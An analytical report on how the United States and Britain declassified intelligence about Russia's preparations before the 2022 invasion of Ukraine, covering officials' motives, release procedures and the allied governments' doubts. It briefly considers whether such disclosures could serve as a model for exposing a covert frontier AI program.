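# The public release of intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a model for AI diplomacy

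## What the United States and Britain disclosed before the invasion

In the twelve weeks before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments published secret intelligence about Russia's preparations. They disclosed troop numbers, the names of Ukrainians whom Moscow might put in power, and incidents that Russian agents might stage as an excuse for war. Russia had annexed the Ukrainian peninsula of Crimea in 2014 and had backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas since then. For much of 2021, it had massed troops near the border while denying that it meant to attack.

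Strategic declassification is the deliberate, authorized release of secret intelligence to influence foreign governments or publics. In 1962 American diplomats showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence there on Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, the intelligence scholars Dylan and Maguire (2022) see the Ukraine releases as an extension of such precedents. They thought it was new for officials to publish intelligence so often, and to do so before the event in the hope of deterring or disrupting it. Much of the effort went into exposing false-flag operations, which are attacks or incidents staged to look like the work of someone else. Exposing an expected false claim or staged event before the adversary can use it is called a prebuttal.

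### How secrets become public

Governments classify information according to the harm its exposure would do. The United States has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and officials may read a document only if they hold the right clearance and need it for their work. Often the fact itself is less sensitive than the way an agency learned it. Intelligence officers protect their "sources and methods", the people and technical means they use to collect information, above all else. Russian investigators might work out who had been in the room from one published sentence about a meeting in the Kremlin. Seto (2022) writes in *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a commentary for Japan's defence research institute, that even the suspicion of a leak can put sources and methods at risk, because a government that thinks it has one will hunt for moles and change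 its encryption.

Raw intelligence is the collected material, such as a satellite image or a recording of a phone call. Finished intelligence is the analysts' assessment of it. Dylan and Maguire add a looser category, the "intelligence-led communication", in which a spokesperson states a finding but releases neither the material nor the assessment. Most of what Washington and London released before the invasion was of this third kind. The exceptions were satellite pictures that outsiders could verify and confidential briefings to trusted journalists. Releasing a very sharp picture is risky because it reveals how good the camera is. Dylan and Maguire recall the unease when Donald Trump, as president, released an unusually detailed image from Iran.

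Officials release secret intelligence by downgrading it, which means lowering a report's classification, often after removing details, so that allies or the public may see it. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the routine. An interagency team sent the intelligence services the items it wanted to use, and experts there marked what could be released, always withholding how they had obtained it. They could work quickly. On the evening of 22 February, with the attack imminent, the State Department's intelligence chief got language cleared in 15 minutes and took it to Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who was still in the building.

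That warning contained intelligence whose classification had been lowered, but it was meant for one reader. American officials used intelligence to persuade other governments, a practice they called intelligence diplomacy, and they did much of this in private.

### The private warnings

The United States began sharing its intelligence privately well before it did so publicly. Jones recounts that in mid-October 2021 advisers showed President Joe Biden an assessment, built from intercepts, human sources and satellite imagery, that Russia was preparing to attack on several fronts, with Kyiv as the main objective. Biden shared some of this with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at a summit in Rome at the end of October. Secretary of State Antony Blinken briefed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in Glasgow on 2 November. William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow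 to tell President Vladimir Putin what the Americans could see. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, presented an assessment, downgraded to a lower classification, to the ambassadors of NATO's 30 member states, several of whom doubted it.

These briefings gave more operational detail than the public releases. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that Russian forces intended to seize Hostomel airport, northwest of Kyiv, and use it to fly in troops. Seto's table of the public disclosures does not include Hostomel. Even in private, the Americans mostly withheld raw intelligence because they feared leaks.

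By 21 November 2021, Bloomberg was reporting the substance of what Washington had told its allies, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US intelligence paints clearer picture of Russia's looming Ukraine invasion*. The intelligence described about 100 Russian battalion tactical groups (self-contained combat units with their own armour and artillery), perhaps 100,000 soldiers, and routes into Ukraine from Crimea, Russia and Belarus. Ukraine had gone public before the United States did. Its defence ministry published its own analysis of the build-up and the likely invasion routes in November, and on the 20th the head of its military intelligence spoke publicly of an attack in January or February.

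### 3 December: the map

In the first planned American release, on 3 December 2021, White House officials gave the Washington Post an unclassified document and intelligence officials spoke to its reporters anonymously. Jones calls this a purposeful leak and a trial run. By that evening, another unnamed official had confirmed to the Associated Press that U.S. intelligence had found Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine (*U.S. intelligence finds Russia planning Ukraine offensive*, 2021).

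*Potential for 175,000 Russian Forces Near Ukraine* (ODNI, 2021), a document from Haines's office, is little more than an annotated map. It shows about 50 battalion tactical groups, some 70,000 troops, along the border and in Crimea. The analysts expected up to 100 groups and 175,000 troops, and listed up to 50 regiments of reservists separately. They also warned in a note that Russia planned to move units to and from the border to hide its intentions, perhaps leaving equipment at training ranges to speed up the final build-up.

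Outsiders could check much of this. The photographs came from a commercial satellite company and had dates, and some had coordinates. Labels mark newly deployed groups at Yelnya and Boyevo in western Russia and new tanks and artillery at Novoozernoye in Crimea. Anyone with the money could order pictures of the same places. Many people outside government also investigated the build-up using public material, and Bellingcat was the best known group among them. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) describes how they followed it through commercial imagery, posts on the messaging service Telegram and even soldiers' profiles on dating apps.

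Outside observers had to take the American agencies' word for the forecast of 175,000 troops and the claim that Moscow was planning an offensive for early 2022. Officials told the New York Times, for *US intelligence sees Russian plan for possible Ukraine invasion* (2021), that the intelligence did not show Putin had decided to carry out the plan. Estimates of the troops already in place also differed. On the same day, Ukraine's defence minister gave parliament a figure of 94,300, well above the American 70,000, though the two governments may have been counting different units.

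### January: operatives, collaborators and blood

The next major release came six weeks later and concerned sabotage. On 13 January Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Russia was preparing the option of fabricating a pretext for invasion. The next day Jen Psaki at the White House and John Kirby at the Pentagon gave details at briefings. They said Russia had already placed operatives in eastern Ukraine for a false-flag operation. The operatives were to target Russia's own proxy forces, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's summary, *Russia prepares "false flag" operation in eastern Ukraine as pretext for invasion*.

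Psaki also gave a timetable. According to the agency report carried by The Moscow Times (2022), the sabotage operation would begin several weeks before an invasion that could start between mid-January and mid-February. Seto applies those dates to the sabotage and puts the invasion some weeks later. The actual invasion fits Seto's version but came more than a week after the window in the agency report. The agency report is probably the safer guide to what Psaki said, because it was written on the day.

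No outsider could confirm that the operatives existed, but another claim in the briefing was easier to test. Psaki said the daily average of Russian-language content casting Ukraine and the West as the aggressors had risen 200 percent from November to December. A researcher could look for such a rise on social media, but could not reproduce the figure without knowing which posts the White House had counted.

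On 20 January the channel was a sanctions notice. The US Treasury, in *Treasury Sanctions Russian-Backed Actors Responsible for Destabilization Activities in Ukraine*, named four Ukrainians whom it accused of working under the direction of the FSB, Russia's security service:

- Taras Kozak, a sitting member of parliament who controlled several news channels and had allegedly used them to spread false stories about Zelensky's circle.
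- Oleh Voloshyn, also a sitting member, accused of working with Russian actors to undermine Ukrainian officials.
- Volodymyr Oliynyk, a former official living in Moscow, who had allegedly gathered information on Ukraine's critical infrastructure.
- Vladimir Sivkovich, a former deputy secretary of the national security council, accused of trying to build support for ceding Crimea.

The Treasury also made the larger charge that Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former officials to take over Ukraine's government and run the country's infrastructure alongside an occupying force. Ukrainians could check who the four were and what Kozak's channels had broadcast, but they had to trust the Treasury about the FSB's orders and the takeover plan. Still, the notice carried more weight than a briefing because it froze any property the four held in the United States.

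Britain followed two days later, on 22 January. In the press release *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (FCDO, 2022), the Foreign Office announced that Russia was looking to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament. It also named four other former politicians with links to Russian intelligence, again including Sivkovich, and said that some of the four were in contact with officers who were planning the attack. The wording about Murayev was narrower than the headline. He was "being considered as a potential candidate", and the Foreign Office did not allege that he had agreed to anything or even knew about the plan.

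The ministry declined to give evidence, the German broadcaster DW reported. Reporters could look up Murayev's public record, but it did not settle much. He led a pro-Russian party, which fitted the charge, but he was also under Russian sanctions, which Euromaidan Press found paradoxical in *UK warns of Russian plan for coup in Ukraine*.

The next disclosure came on 28 January, when a Reuters exclusive cited unnamed American officials as saying that Russia had moved blood and other medical supplies to its forces near the border. Jones describes this as a public revelation by the administration, while Seto lists it as a set of leaks. Seto's label seems more accurate because the officials were unnamed. Blood spoils within weeks, and an army on exercise has little use for large stocks of it, so the report, if true, suggested that Russia was preparing for combat. Jones also mentions field hospitals,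 which satellite photographs can show, although they cannot show whether the hospitals hold blood.

The United States also continued to give troop counts. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, January 31, 2022* (2022), Psaki cited more than 100,000 Russian troops on Ukraine's borders and a surge of 5,000 into Belarus. In the same answer, she mentioned a possible false-flag operation.

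### February: the video and the countdown

On 3 February, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, described the most elaborate of the alleged plots. He told reporters that Russia was planning to fabricate an attack by Ukrainian forces, and that one option was a propaganda film with graphic scenes of false explosions and corpses (State Department (2022) transcript). The film would show actors playing Russian-speaking mourners, Ukrainian military equipment, and Turkish-made drones of a type that Ukraine flew. Price said the government had declassified the finding in the hope of deterring Russia, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022).

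Outsiders had almost no evidence by which to judge the claim. The Americans released no footage, and if the warning succeeded, there would never be any. The Washington Examiner reported that Matt Lee of the Associated Press pressed Price for evidence at the briefing and brought up the false claims about Iraq. British officials said they had done their own analysis and agreed. This was some support, but not fully independent, because the two countries had been collecting and analysing intelligence on Russia together since mid-2021. The only circumstance anyone could observe was the timing, as Russia's lower house was about to take up a bill to recognize the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine as independent.

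Jones writes that on 10 February the intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack around the 16th or 17th. The next day Sullivan publicly told Americans to leave Ukraine at once and said an invasion could come "any day now", but gave no date. Accounts differ on the dates of Sullivan's warnings. The Cipher Brief, in *The US is Engaging in a Strategy to Share Intelligence on Russia*, dates his warning about a false-flag pretext to 12 February, and Seto lists under the 13th Sullivan's view that Russia might attack before the Beijing Olympics closed on the 20th. Sullivan probably repeated the message over several days. Outsiders could test such a forecast only by waiting. Russia had not invaded by the 17th, or by the end of the Games.

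On 15 February, Russia announced that it was pulling troops back. The next day American officials, again anonymously, told the press that Russia had instead added perhaps 7,000 troops. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said on the record that there was no de-escalation on the ground, and Britain said it could not confirm a withdrawal. Commercial satellite images could be used to check whether Russia was withdrawing, though not the exact number of troops it had added.

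Two days later Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on Ukrainian banks. She told the public that technical data tied Russian computers to heavy traffic aimed at Ukrainian addresses, while officials shared the underlying intelligence with Ukraine and European governments. The last release before the war was another leak. On 23 February news outlets reported that Washington had warned Kyiv to expect a full-scale attack within 48 hours, and the attack began the next morning.

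British Defence Intelligence, the defence ministry's analytical arm, became known in this period for short daily updates on social media. Dylan and Maguire discuss these updates with the pre-invasion releases but describe them as reports on Russian military progress, and Seto places them after the fighting started, so they belong mostly to the war itself. But they introduced the public to the analysts' formal language, in which a phrase such as "highly likely" corresponds to a band on a standard probability scale shared by British agencies. A reader who knew the scale could tell how sure the analysts were, but not the reasons for their confidence.

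### From troop movements to pretexts

According to Dylan and Maguire, the warnings from November into January relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive imagery, and concerned Russia's forces and what it might do with them. The disclosures in January and February about the Kremlin's search for a pretext were more frequent and more detailed, and probably drew on more sensitive material. They offer two explanations for the change. Russian planning may have reached the stage where there were plots to expose, or Western officials may have begun to give up on deterring the invasion and turned to denying Russia a cover story for it. The two explanations are compatible, and choosing between them would require documents that are still secret.

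The drift was uneven, as the blood supplies and the false withdrawal show, but it meant that the governments were asking their audience to take more on trust. In December sceptics could look at a photograph and argue about what the troops were for, whereas by 3 February they had only a spokesman's description of a film that might not have been shot yet.

Officials were more cautious about whether Putin had decided to invade. Through January they spoke of plans, options and things Russia could do. This matched at least some of the classified intelligence. The Intercept (2022), citing current and former intelligence officials, reported that the CIA judged in classified reports in December and January that Putin had not yet decided. According to Jones, however, CIA director Burns returned from Moscow in November believing that Putin had already made the decision.

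### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, which need very large amounts of computing power to train. A covert AI program is a frontier AI project whose existence, scale or purpose a government hides from other states. If another government discovered such a program through its spies or satellites, it would face much the same choice as Biden did in the autumn of 2021, between protecting its sources and publishing enough to get other countries to act. A large data centre, like a tank park, is hard to hide from a satellite. But outsiders would have to take claims about what its computers are training, and why, largely on trust, as with the film plot of 3 February. The Ukraine case raises the question of whether published intelligence could rally states against a danger of that kind.

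## Officials' accounts of why they broke with secrecy

According to participants, Joe Biden made the decision to publish. Burns told Politico in 2023, in an oral history that Jones quotes, that the president chose "relatively early on" to declassify some of the intelligence. Jon Finer, who was Sullivan's deputy, said in a speech that July that many officials who read the intelligence in August 2021 doubted that Putin intended a full-scale war. By October their morning reading included lines such as "Putin probably prepared to risk war over Ukraine". *Doubling Down on Transparency and Downgraded Intelligence*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, covers the speech.

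The White House considered the usual responses, which were to share the material with a few allies, work quietly through a small circle of partners, or warn Russia publicly without revealing how much it knew. Finer said Biden went further because a major land war in Europe involving a nuclear power was not an ordinary crisis.

The decision came in steps, and Putin was one of the first people to hear downgraded intelligence. For *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, an article in TIME, Calabresi (2024) interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, including Eric Green, then the senior Russia specialist on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Green said the staff had the October briefing downgraded so that Burns could use it in Moscow without exposing sources. Burns made no progress there, and the European allies the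 Americans briefed next were sceptical. Haines has recalled that Biden then told his advisers, "We need to start sharing intelligence." Sharing did not necessarily mean publishing, but within weeks the White House was preparing its first public release.

### The memory of 2014

Many of the same people had been in government in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. Dylan and Maguire write that senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from saying publicly what it knew about the Russian troops in Crimea and Donbas, who wore no insignia and whom Moscow disowned. The agencies would not even let the White House tell NATO, so the alliance published commercial satellite pictures of the forces along the border instead.

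Sullivan had served in the Obama administration. In Jones's account, Sullivan and his colleagues believed they now understood Russia's methods and had enough warning to do something about them. As vice president, Biden had been Obama's main contact with the Ukrainian government and had visited Ukraine six times. He saw the country as the front line of a larger contest with Putin.

Emily Horne, the NSC's spokeswoman, gave the same explanation before the invasion. She said the government had learned a lot since 2014 about how Russia used information and how to counter it. Western intelligence officials also pointed to Georgia in 2008 and Syria in 2015, where they had kept quiet. Disclosure might not have saved Crimea, which Russia took within weeks. But the memory of these episodes helps explain why the White House pressed the agencies so hard in 2021.

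### Sorting the reasons

Dylan and Maguire distinguish five motives for using intelligence to influence outsiders:

- **Support:** a government wants to justify its own actions, before or after it takes them.
- **Action:** it wants to change what its partners decide or do.
- **Resilience:** it wants to forewarn people so that they can protect themselves.
- **Incrimination:** it wants to expose what an adversary has done or is planning, and so make it pay a price.
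- **Third-party pressure:** journalists or private investigators may reveal the matter anyway, so the government would rather speak first.

Much of what officials have said fits the view that incrimination was the main motive over Ukraine. Burns (2023) said in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, a lecture at Ditchley in England, that careful declassification had helped deny Putin the false narratives he had often invented before. He had said much the same at a cybersecurity conference in September 2022, according to Defense One (2022), and he said it again in the talk excerpted in Russia Matters' *William Burns at George W. Bush Presidential Center*. The repetition shows that this was his settled view, though it is one man's testimony.

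Deterrence also falls under incrimination in this scheme, because exposure was supposed to make the consequences of an attack worse for Russia. Green said Burns's trip was meant to convince the Russians that they could not achieve surprise. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament on 25 January 2022 that Britain had declassified "compelling intelligence" to help achieve "credible deterrence".

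Finer's speech most clearly expresses the wish to persuade allies to act. If other governments shared Washington's picture of Russia's plans, they could agree before the invasion on sanctions, export controls and aid to Ukraine, which Finer said usually take weeks to negotiate. Haines later said at an event at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) that "Europe didn't believe us." According to SIPA's summary, she said the United States released images and assessments to build credibility as well as to deter Russia. Dylan and Maguire add that another purpose was to put pressure on hesitant governments, such as those in Paris and Berlin. These governments could take no action after a private briefing, but that was harder once their own parliaments and newspapers were asking about the same intelligence.

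Third-party pressure is easy to miss because officials seldom admit to it. Green came close when he told Calabresi that if the White House had kept the intelligence secret and it later "came out that we knew", its position would have been untenable. According to Calabresi, Sullivan and Finer were both former journalists and appreciated the value of being first. The build-up was not going to stay secret anyway, because commercial satellites were photographing the border and amateurs were studying the pictures.

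Commercial satellites also let officials show the Russian troop concentrations without revealing what the government's own satellites could do. NSC staff looked for commercial photographs of the concentrations they had already seen through American spy satellites, and included them in the package they gave to the Washington Post in December. Jones writes that the administration also expected private analysts and social media users to verify and amplify its message.

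There is less evidence in officials' accounts that resilience and support were motives. Finer said disclosure allowed Washington to warn Ukraine well ahead of the invasion, which is a clear example of resilience. Green spoke of "a duty to inform the public", but that is a moral reason that would hold even if the public could do nothing with the information. As for support, Dylan and Maguire argue that the releases helped governments justify sanctions and arms for Ukraine. They also suspect that officials were thinking of the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan in mid-2021. Officials rarely volunteer that they want to repair their own reputations, so their silence is weak evidence against that motive.

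Officials also gave a reason that fits none of the five, which is that intelligence is worth having only if it is used. An official involved in the American discussions told the BBC that people would ask, "What is the point of knowing all of this", if they could not do anything with it. The quotation appears in the BBC's *Ukraine*, published in April 2022 and based largely on anonymous interviews. Fleming (2022), the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made the same argument a few weeks after the invasion. In *Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine*, he said intelligence was "only worth collecting if we use it". Intelligence officers have usually preferred to keep intelligence secret, because they don't want to risk a source that takes years to develop for the sake of a press briefing.

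### From deterring Russia to discrediting its story

Officials' stated aim changed over time. In late January, Johnson spoke of deterrence. In the week before the invasion, Biden said that by exposing Russia's plans the United States was trying "to remove any reason Russia may give to justify invading Ukraine". As the attack began, Richard Moore, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), said that no amount of Russian disinformation could now disguise an attack that was long planned and unprovoked. In later speeches, Burns talked about false narratives and barely mentioned deterrence.

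The dates fit Dylan and Maguire's suggestion that deterrence gave way to denying Russia a cover story, but the change was probably less clean. Burns, the CIA director, says he came back from Moscow convinced that Russia would attack, so he had little faith in deterrence a month before the first planned release. Jones also describes the White House arguing before that release that early exposure might deprive Putin of an excuse to invade. Officials probably had both aims from the start and put more weight on denying Russia a cover story as deterrence looked less likely to work. After 24 February, they also had an obvious incentive to talk about the aim they could claim to have met.

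Nearly all of the testimony is limited by when it was given and who gave it. The fullest accounts date from between April 2022 and 2024, after the warnings had proved right, and come from people who designed the policy or carried it out. By contrast, shortly before the invasion, TIME called the releases an ambitious act of transparency that had not necessarily brought "tangible dividends so far", and compared them with the American claims about Iraq.

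The 2022 releases failed to deter Russia, and their reputation rests on the invasion having proved them right. If Putin had called off the attack, the same officials might have had to defend themselves before an inquiry in 2023. Dylan and Maguire call this the risk of the self-negating prophecy, in which a warning prevents the event and then looks mistaken. In 1961, Britain sent troops to Kuwait to stop an Iraqi attack that British intelligence agencies thought was imminent. The attack never came, and the assessment looked wrong.

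Officials also gave more reasons over time. In 2024 Sullivan told Calabresi that declassification might begin to address disinformation, excessive classification and public distrust of the intelligence agencies. The last two seem more like benefits officials noticed once the program was running than reasons for starting it in a hurry in 2021.

Officials' terms for the practice also came late. Finer spoke in 2023 of "what we now refer to as strategic downgrades". Jones credits the phrase "intelligence diplomacy" to State Department officials, citing a September 2022 speech in Austin by Brett Holmgren, the department's intelligence chief. The agenda for the Clements Center's *From 9/11 to Great Power Competition* lists the speech as "The Future of Intelligence Support to Diplomacy". Holmgren later used the phrase in the title of a Foreign Policy essay, which Nepal Page reprinted as *The Age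 of Intelligence Diplomacy*. The essay draws lessons about the risks of intelligence diplomacy from Iraq and about its opportunities from Ukraine.

In his Ditchley lecture, Burns used "intelligence diplomacy" differently, to mean the personal contact that spy chiefs keep up with allies and enemies, sometimes where a visit from a diplomat might imply formal recognition. The phrase therefore had no agreed meaning, and using it for the events of autumn 2021 may make a series of improvised decisions look more like a doctrine than they were.

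### From request to release

Calabresi gives the most detailed description of how an American secret reached the public. By early 2024 the procedure ran as follows:

1. White House officials saw a piece of intelligence that they wanted to make public, and asked Sullivan for permission to try. This happened about once a week, and he agreed roughly two-thirds of the time.
2. The NSC's intelligence staff edited the item to hide where it came from. They had learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics, and not for whole finished reports.
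3. They sent the request over a classified network to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Haines's office. A standard form recorded the deadline, who wanted the item and who would use it, the proposed wording, the origin of the intelligence and the case for releasing it.
4. Haines's office, where fewer than ten people did this work, agreed on the wording with the agency that had produced the secret. Some cases went up to Burns or the head of another agency.
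5. A spokesperson or a chosen reporter received the cleared text, often combined with commercial images and other public material.

Requests to downgrade classified intelligence normally took weeks, but they could take only days. On 27 September 2023 an intelligence agency told a Balkans specialist at the White House that Serbian forces were massing near Kosovo. Two days later John Kirby, by then the NSC's spokesman, described their artillery and tanks to reporters on a video call.

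In the months before the invasion, the system was much rougher. Requests began as emails, mainly from Biden, Sullivan and the White House staff, to an office that had been used to one or two a month. The form came later, and so did at least some of the tests that a request had to pass. Kirby said a release had to support Ukraine's success on the battlefield, strengthen NATO and avoid drawing the United States into the war, and the first of these makes sense only after the fighting had started. Finer's "guardrails" give priority to intelligence about attacks on civilians and civilian infrastructure, which suggests that they also date from the war. Kirby said the intelligence must also rest on high-confidence assessments. That rule was a response to Iraq and could have applied from the beginning, though Calabresi does not date it.

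Sullivan told Calabresi that the final decision on each item "rests with the professionals in the intelligence community". That is probably how it usually worked, but the president has the authority to declassify, and Biden had told the agencies he wanted this done. The agencies had more control over the wording of a release than over whether there would be a campaign. It is hard to know how often they refused. Haines's office would not tell Calabresi how many requests were for public release and how many were for private or covert use.

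The agencies hesitated mainly because they can lose a source by publishing its secrets. British codebreakers used to teach new recruits about this risk with a story from 1927, which Dylan and Maguire retell. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament, Moscow changed its codes, and Britain lost much of its access to high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next two decades.

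Just before the invasion, Burton Gerber, a former CIA station chief in Moscow, worried that if Putin knew where his government was compromised, he might be planting threats for the Americans to find and announce. "I think our side has said too much," Gerber said. Another former CIA official feared misuse at home, telling Calabresi that the White House now had a "declassification weapon" that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

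Officials involved in the program say the doubters inside the agencies changed their minds once they saw how carefully the White House used their material. This is the program managers' account of their critics, and some intelligence officers still wanted in 2024 to confine the practice to Ukraine. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, infers from the scale of the releases that policymakers increasingly think the benefits outweigh the risks, though policymakers do not have to replace lost sources. Burns, who worked as both a policymaker and an intelligence official, supported disclosure with reservations. At a September 2022 appearance covered by The Record, he said it should remain "the exception, not the rule" and that the surest way to lose access to intelligence was to be reckless with it.

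### The British path

The BBC found that some people in the British government could hardly believe the reports of Russian planning from GCHQ and MI6, because they could not imagine a major land war in Europe in the 21st century. The mood changed late in 2021, when the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the government's agreed intelligence assessments, judged an invasion "highly likely". According to Dylan and Maguire, officials started vetting material from GCHQ, MI6 and their American partners for release only after this assessment.

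The British government formally assessed the intelligence before publicising it because of its experience with Iraq. In September 2002, Tony Blair's government had published a dossier on Iraqi weapons to make its case to the public, and much of the intelligence turned out to be wrong. The BBC describes the public use of intelligence in that period as haphazard and improvised. The intelligence services' reputation suffered for years, and the government introduced stricter rules for assessing secret information before anyone could use it publicly.

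The British still released intelligence quickly under these rules. One intelligence official recalled seeing highly classified material on his desk one day and in the news the next. Presumably single items could be released fast because the committee had already made the difficult overall judgement. But the rules gave outsiders nothing more to examine. In the case of the alleged plan to install Yevhen Murayev, for instance, the public had to trust a procedure it could not see.

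Britain also had more successful experiences than Iraq to draw on. After Russian agents tried to kill the defector Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the government shared intelligence privately and publicly to persuade its partners to act, and they expelled 153 Russian intelligence officers. In 2016 it had set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which publicly blamed foreign states for hacking, and in 2017 it had set up a team to assess threats from hostile states. Dylan and Maguire point out that Britain therefore had some of the machinery for vetting and releasing intelligence before the Ukraine crisis.

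In early February 2022 the British government set up the Government Information Cell to manage declassified intelligence. Its staff came from several departments and included specialists in disinformation and behavioural science. They produced material in Russian, Ukrainian, German, Arabic and Mandarin. Fleming said the cell "deals in facts, not falsehoods", but it also sought to persuade, and hired advertising agencies to pass its messages through intermediaries whom the target audiences would find more credible than the government.

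An ally of Liz Truss, then foreign secretary and one of the cell's champions, said she thought Britain had been wrong to scrap its Cold War capability to counter propaganda. The Information Research Department, which had done that work, usually hid the government's role. The cell's methods suggest that British officials wanted more from disclosure than an accurate public record, even if everything they released was true.

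Fleming was still enthusiastic about the releases that December. In a radio interview reported in City A.M.'s *Russia's war in Ukraine marks 'sea change' in use of intelligence*, he said they had helped to counter Moscow's claim that Ukraine was threatening its neighbour, but conceded that they had been more effective in the West than elsewhere.

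## How allied governments and Kyiv judged the warnings

Western governments were also sceptical at first. When Avril Haines briefed NATO in Brussels in mid-November 2021, most of the officials who heard her doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine on the scale she described. *A War Foretold*, Shaun Walker's (2026) investigation for The Guardian, reprinted in the Taipei Times, gives the fullest account of their reasons. Walker interviewed more than 100 intelligence, military, diplomatic and political insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. Many spoke anonymously, and all of them knew by then who had been right. Jones's monograph describes many of the same events, but it draws on Walker and on a Washington Post reconstruction from August 2022, so agreement between these accounts is not always independent confirmation.

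Haines spoke to the alliance's ambassadors. She also spoke to its intelligence chiefs, with support from Richard Moore of MI6. According to Jones, the ambassadors of Britain, Canada, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed with her. The Washington Post reported that only Britain and the Baltic states were fully convinced, according to *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), a summary by Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes the Post's account of a British official who stood up, gestured toward Haines and said, "She's right."

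Most of the governments that agreed with the warnings had not needed the briefing. Britain had already seen most of the American material through Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of English-speaking countries, and had its own sources. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reached much the same view, judging in its annual report that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. Neither Walker nor Jones names a government that changed its mind in Brussels.

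The doubters disagreed about what Russia was doing. French and German officials asked what Russia could gain from an invasion, and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had near the border. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt at intimidation. Members on NATO's eastern and south-eastern edge tended to expect a limited attack. Some officials worried that a strong response from the alliance would provoke the invasion the Americans were warning about.

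### Paris and Berlin

Étienne de Poncins, then French ambassador in Kyiv, told Walker that France had "all the same information about the troops at the border" but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". French commanders have said much the same in statements collected in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024). France's military intelligence directorate had followed the Russian forces since their exercise with Belarus in September. It concluded that conquering Ukraine would come at what Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, called "a monstrous cost", and that Russia had other options. If Russia did attack, the directorate expected it to wait for better weather.

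President Emmanuel Macron acted on a similar view. After six hours of talks in the Kremlin in February, he announced that he had "secured an assurance" from Putin that Russia would not escalate. French intelligence came to accept that some kind of military action was possible, but still ruled out an assault on Kyiv. According to Gustafson and colleagues, intelligence that NATO allies shared on the evening before the attack finally persuaded the military directorate. The news did not reach de Poncins, who learned of the invasion when the sound of missiles woke him. The directorate's head, General Eric Vidaud, soon lost his job, although Dylan and Maguire note that France's foreign intelligence service had also been wrong.

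Britain sent several delegations to brief the French and the Germans, and one British official told Walker that "huge amounts of effort" went into persuading them. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to, which was close to what American officials were saying at the time. Shortly before the invasion, however, he reportedly told CIA director William Burns that it was not going to happen. Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, did not believe Antony Blinken's warnings either.

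Late on 23 February Kahl, the German spy chief, landed in Kyiv for talks. The foreign ministry in Berlin ordered its remaining diplomats to leave by road that night, but Kahl turned down a place in the convoy because he had meetings the next day. Polish intelligence officers had to help him get out along roads full of refugees. Kahl stayed even though his own government knew enough to evacuate its embassy. His presence in Kyiv is therefore poor evidence that Washington had not shared its intelligence widely with allies, although an opinion article in The Moscow Times calls it "fairly good proof".

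Kahl later said he had known the dangers and had gone at Ukraine's request. He conceded in 2023 that the Americans and British had been a "little more courageous" in their assessments. Michaels reports in *Caught off guard?* (2024) that BND officials say they gave warnings that policymakers did not heed. Their claim may be true of some reports, but it is hard to reconcile with what Kahl is said to have told Burns.

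### Warsaw

Poland's doubts about the warnings are the most instructive because its government was not soft on Russia. Its foreign intelligence agency had good sources in neighbouring Belarus. Piotr Krawczyk, who ran the agency at the time, said the Russian troops who would have to march on Kyiv from there were mostly new recruits, short of ammunition, fuel, training and leadership. The Poles concluded that this force was meant to draw Ukrainian troops away from a limited attack in Donbas. Krawczyk also assumed that Russia's own spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome the invaders.

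The Poles changed their minds in the last two weeks before the invasion, about ten days before the French did, partly because of new intelligence about those same troops. Poland had been watching the units that mattered. On the evening of 23 February, the Polish ambassador in Kyiv received a one-paragraph telegram from Warsaw stating that the invasion would start that night.

### Kyiv

Ukraine received more warnings than anyone. The CIA and MI6 sent Kyiv memos at the end of October 2021. In early November two American officials who had travelled to Moscow with Burns flew on to Kyiv to brief senior Ukrainians. Eric Green, one of the two, recalled telling them that this was not a normal warning and asking them to trust the Americans. In mid-November Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told President Volodymyr Zelensky that the question was when Russia would invade, and urged him to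 prepare before it began.

Zelensky was unmoved. That month he secretly sent a senior security official to a European capital to tell its leaders that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to put pressure on Russia. In January, a week after Burns had briefed him in person on Russia's plan to seize Hostomel airport, he told Ukrainians in a video to breathe deeply and not rush out to buy food and matches, and said they would be grilling meat as usual that summer.

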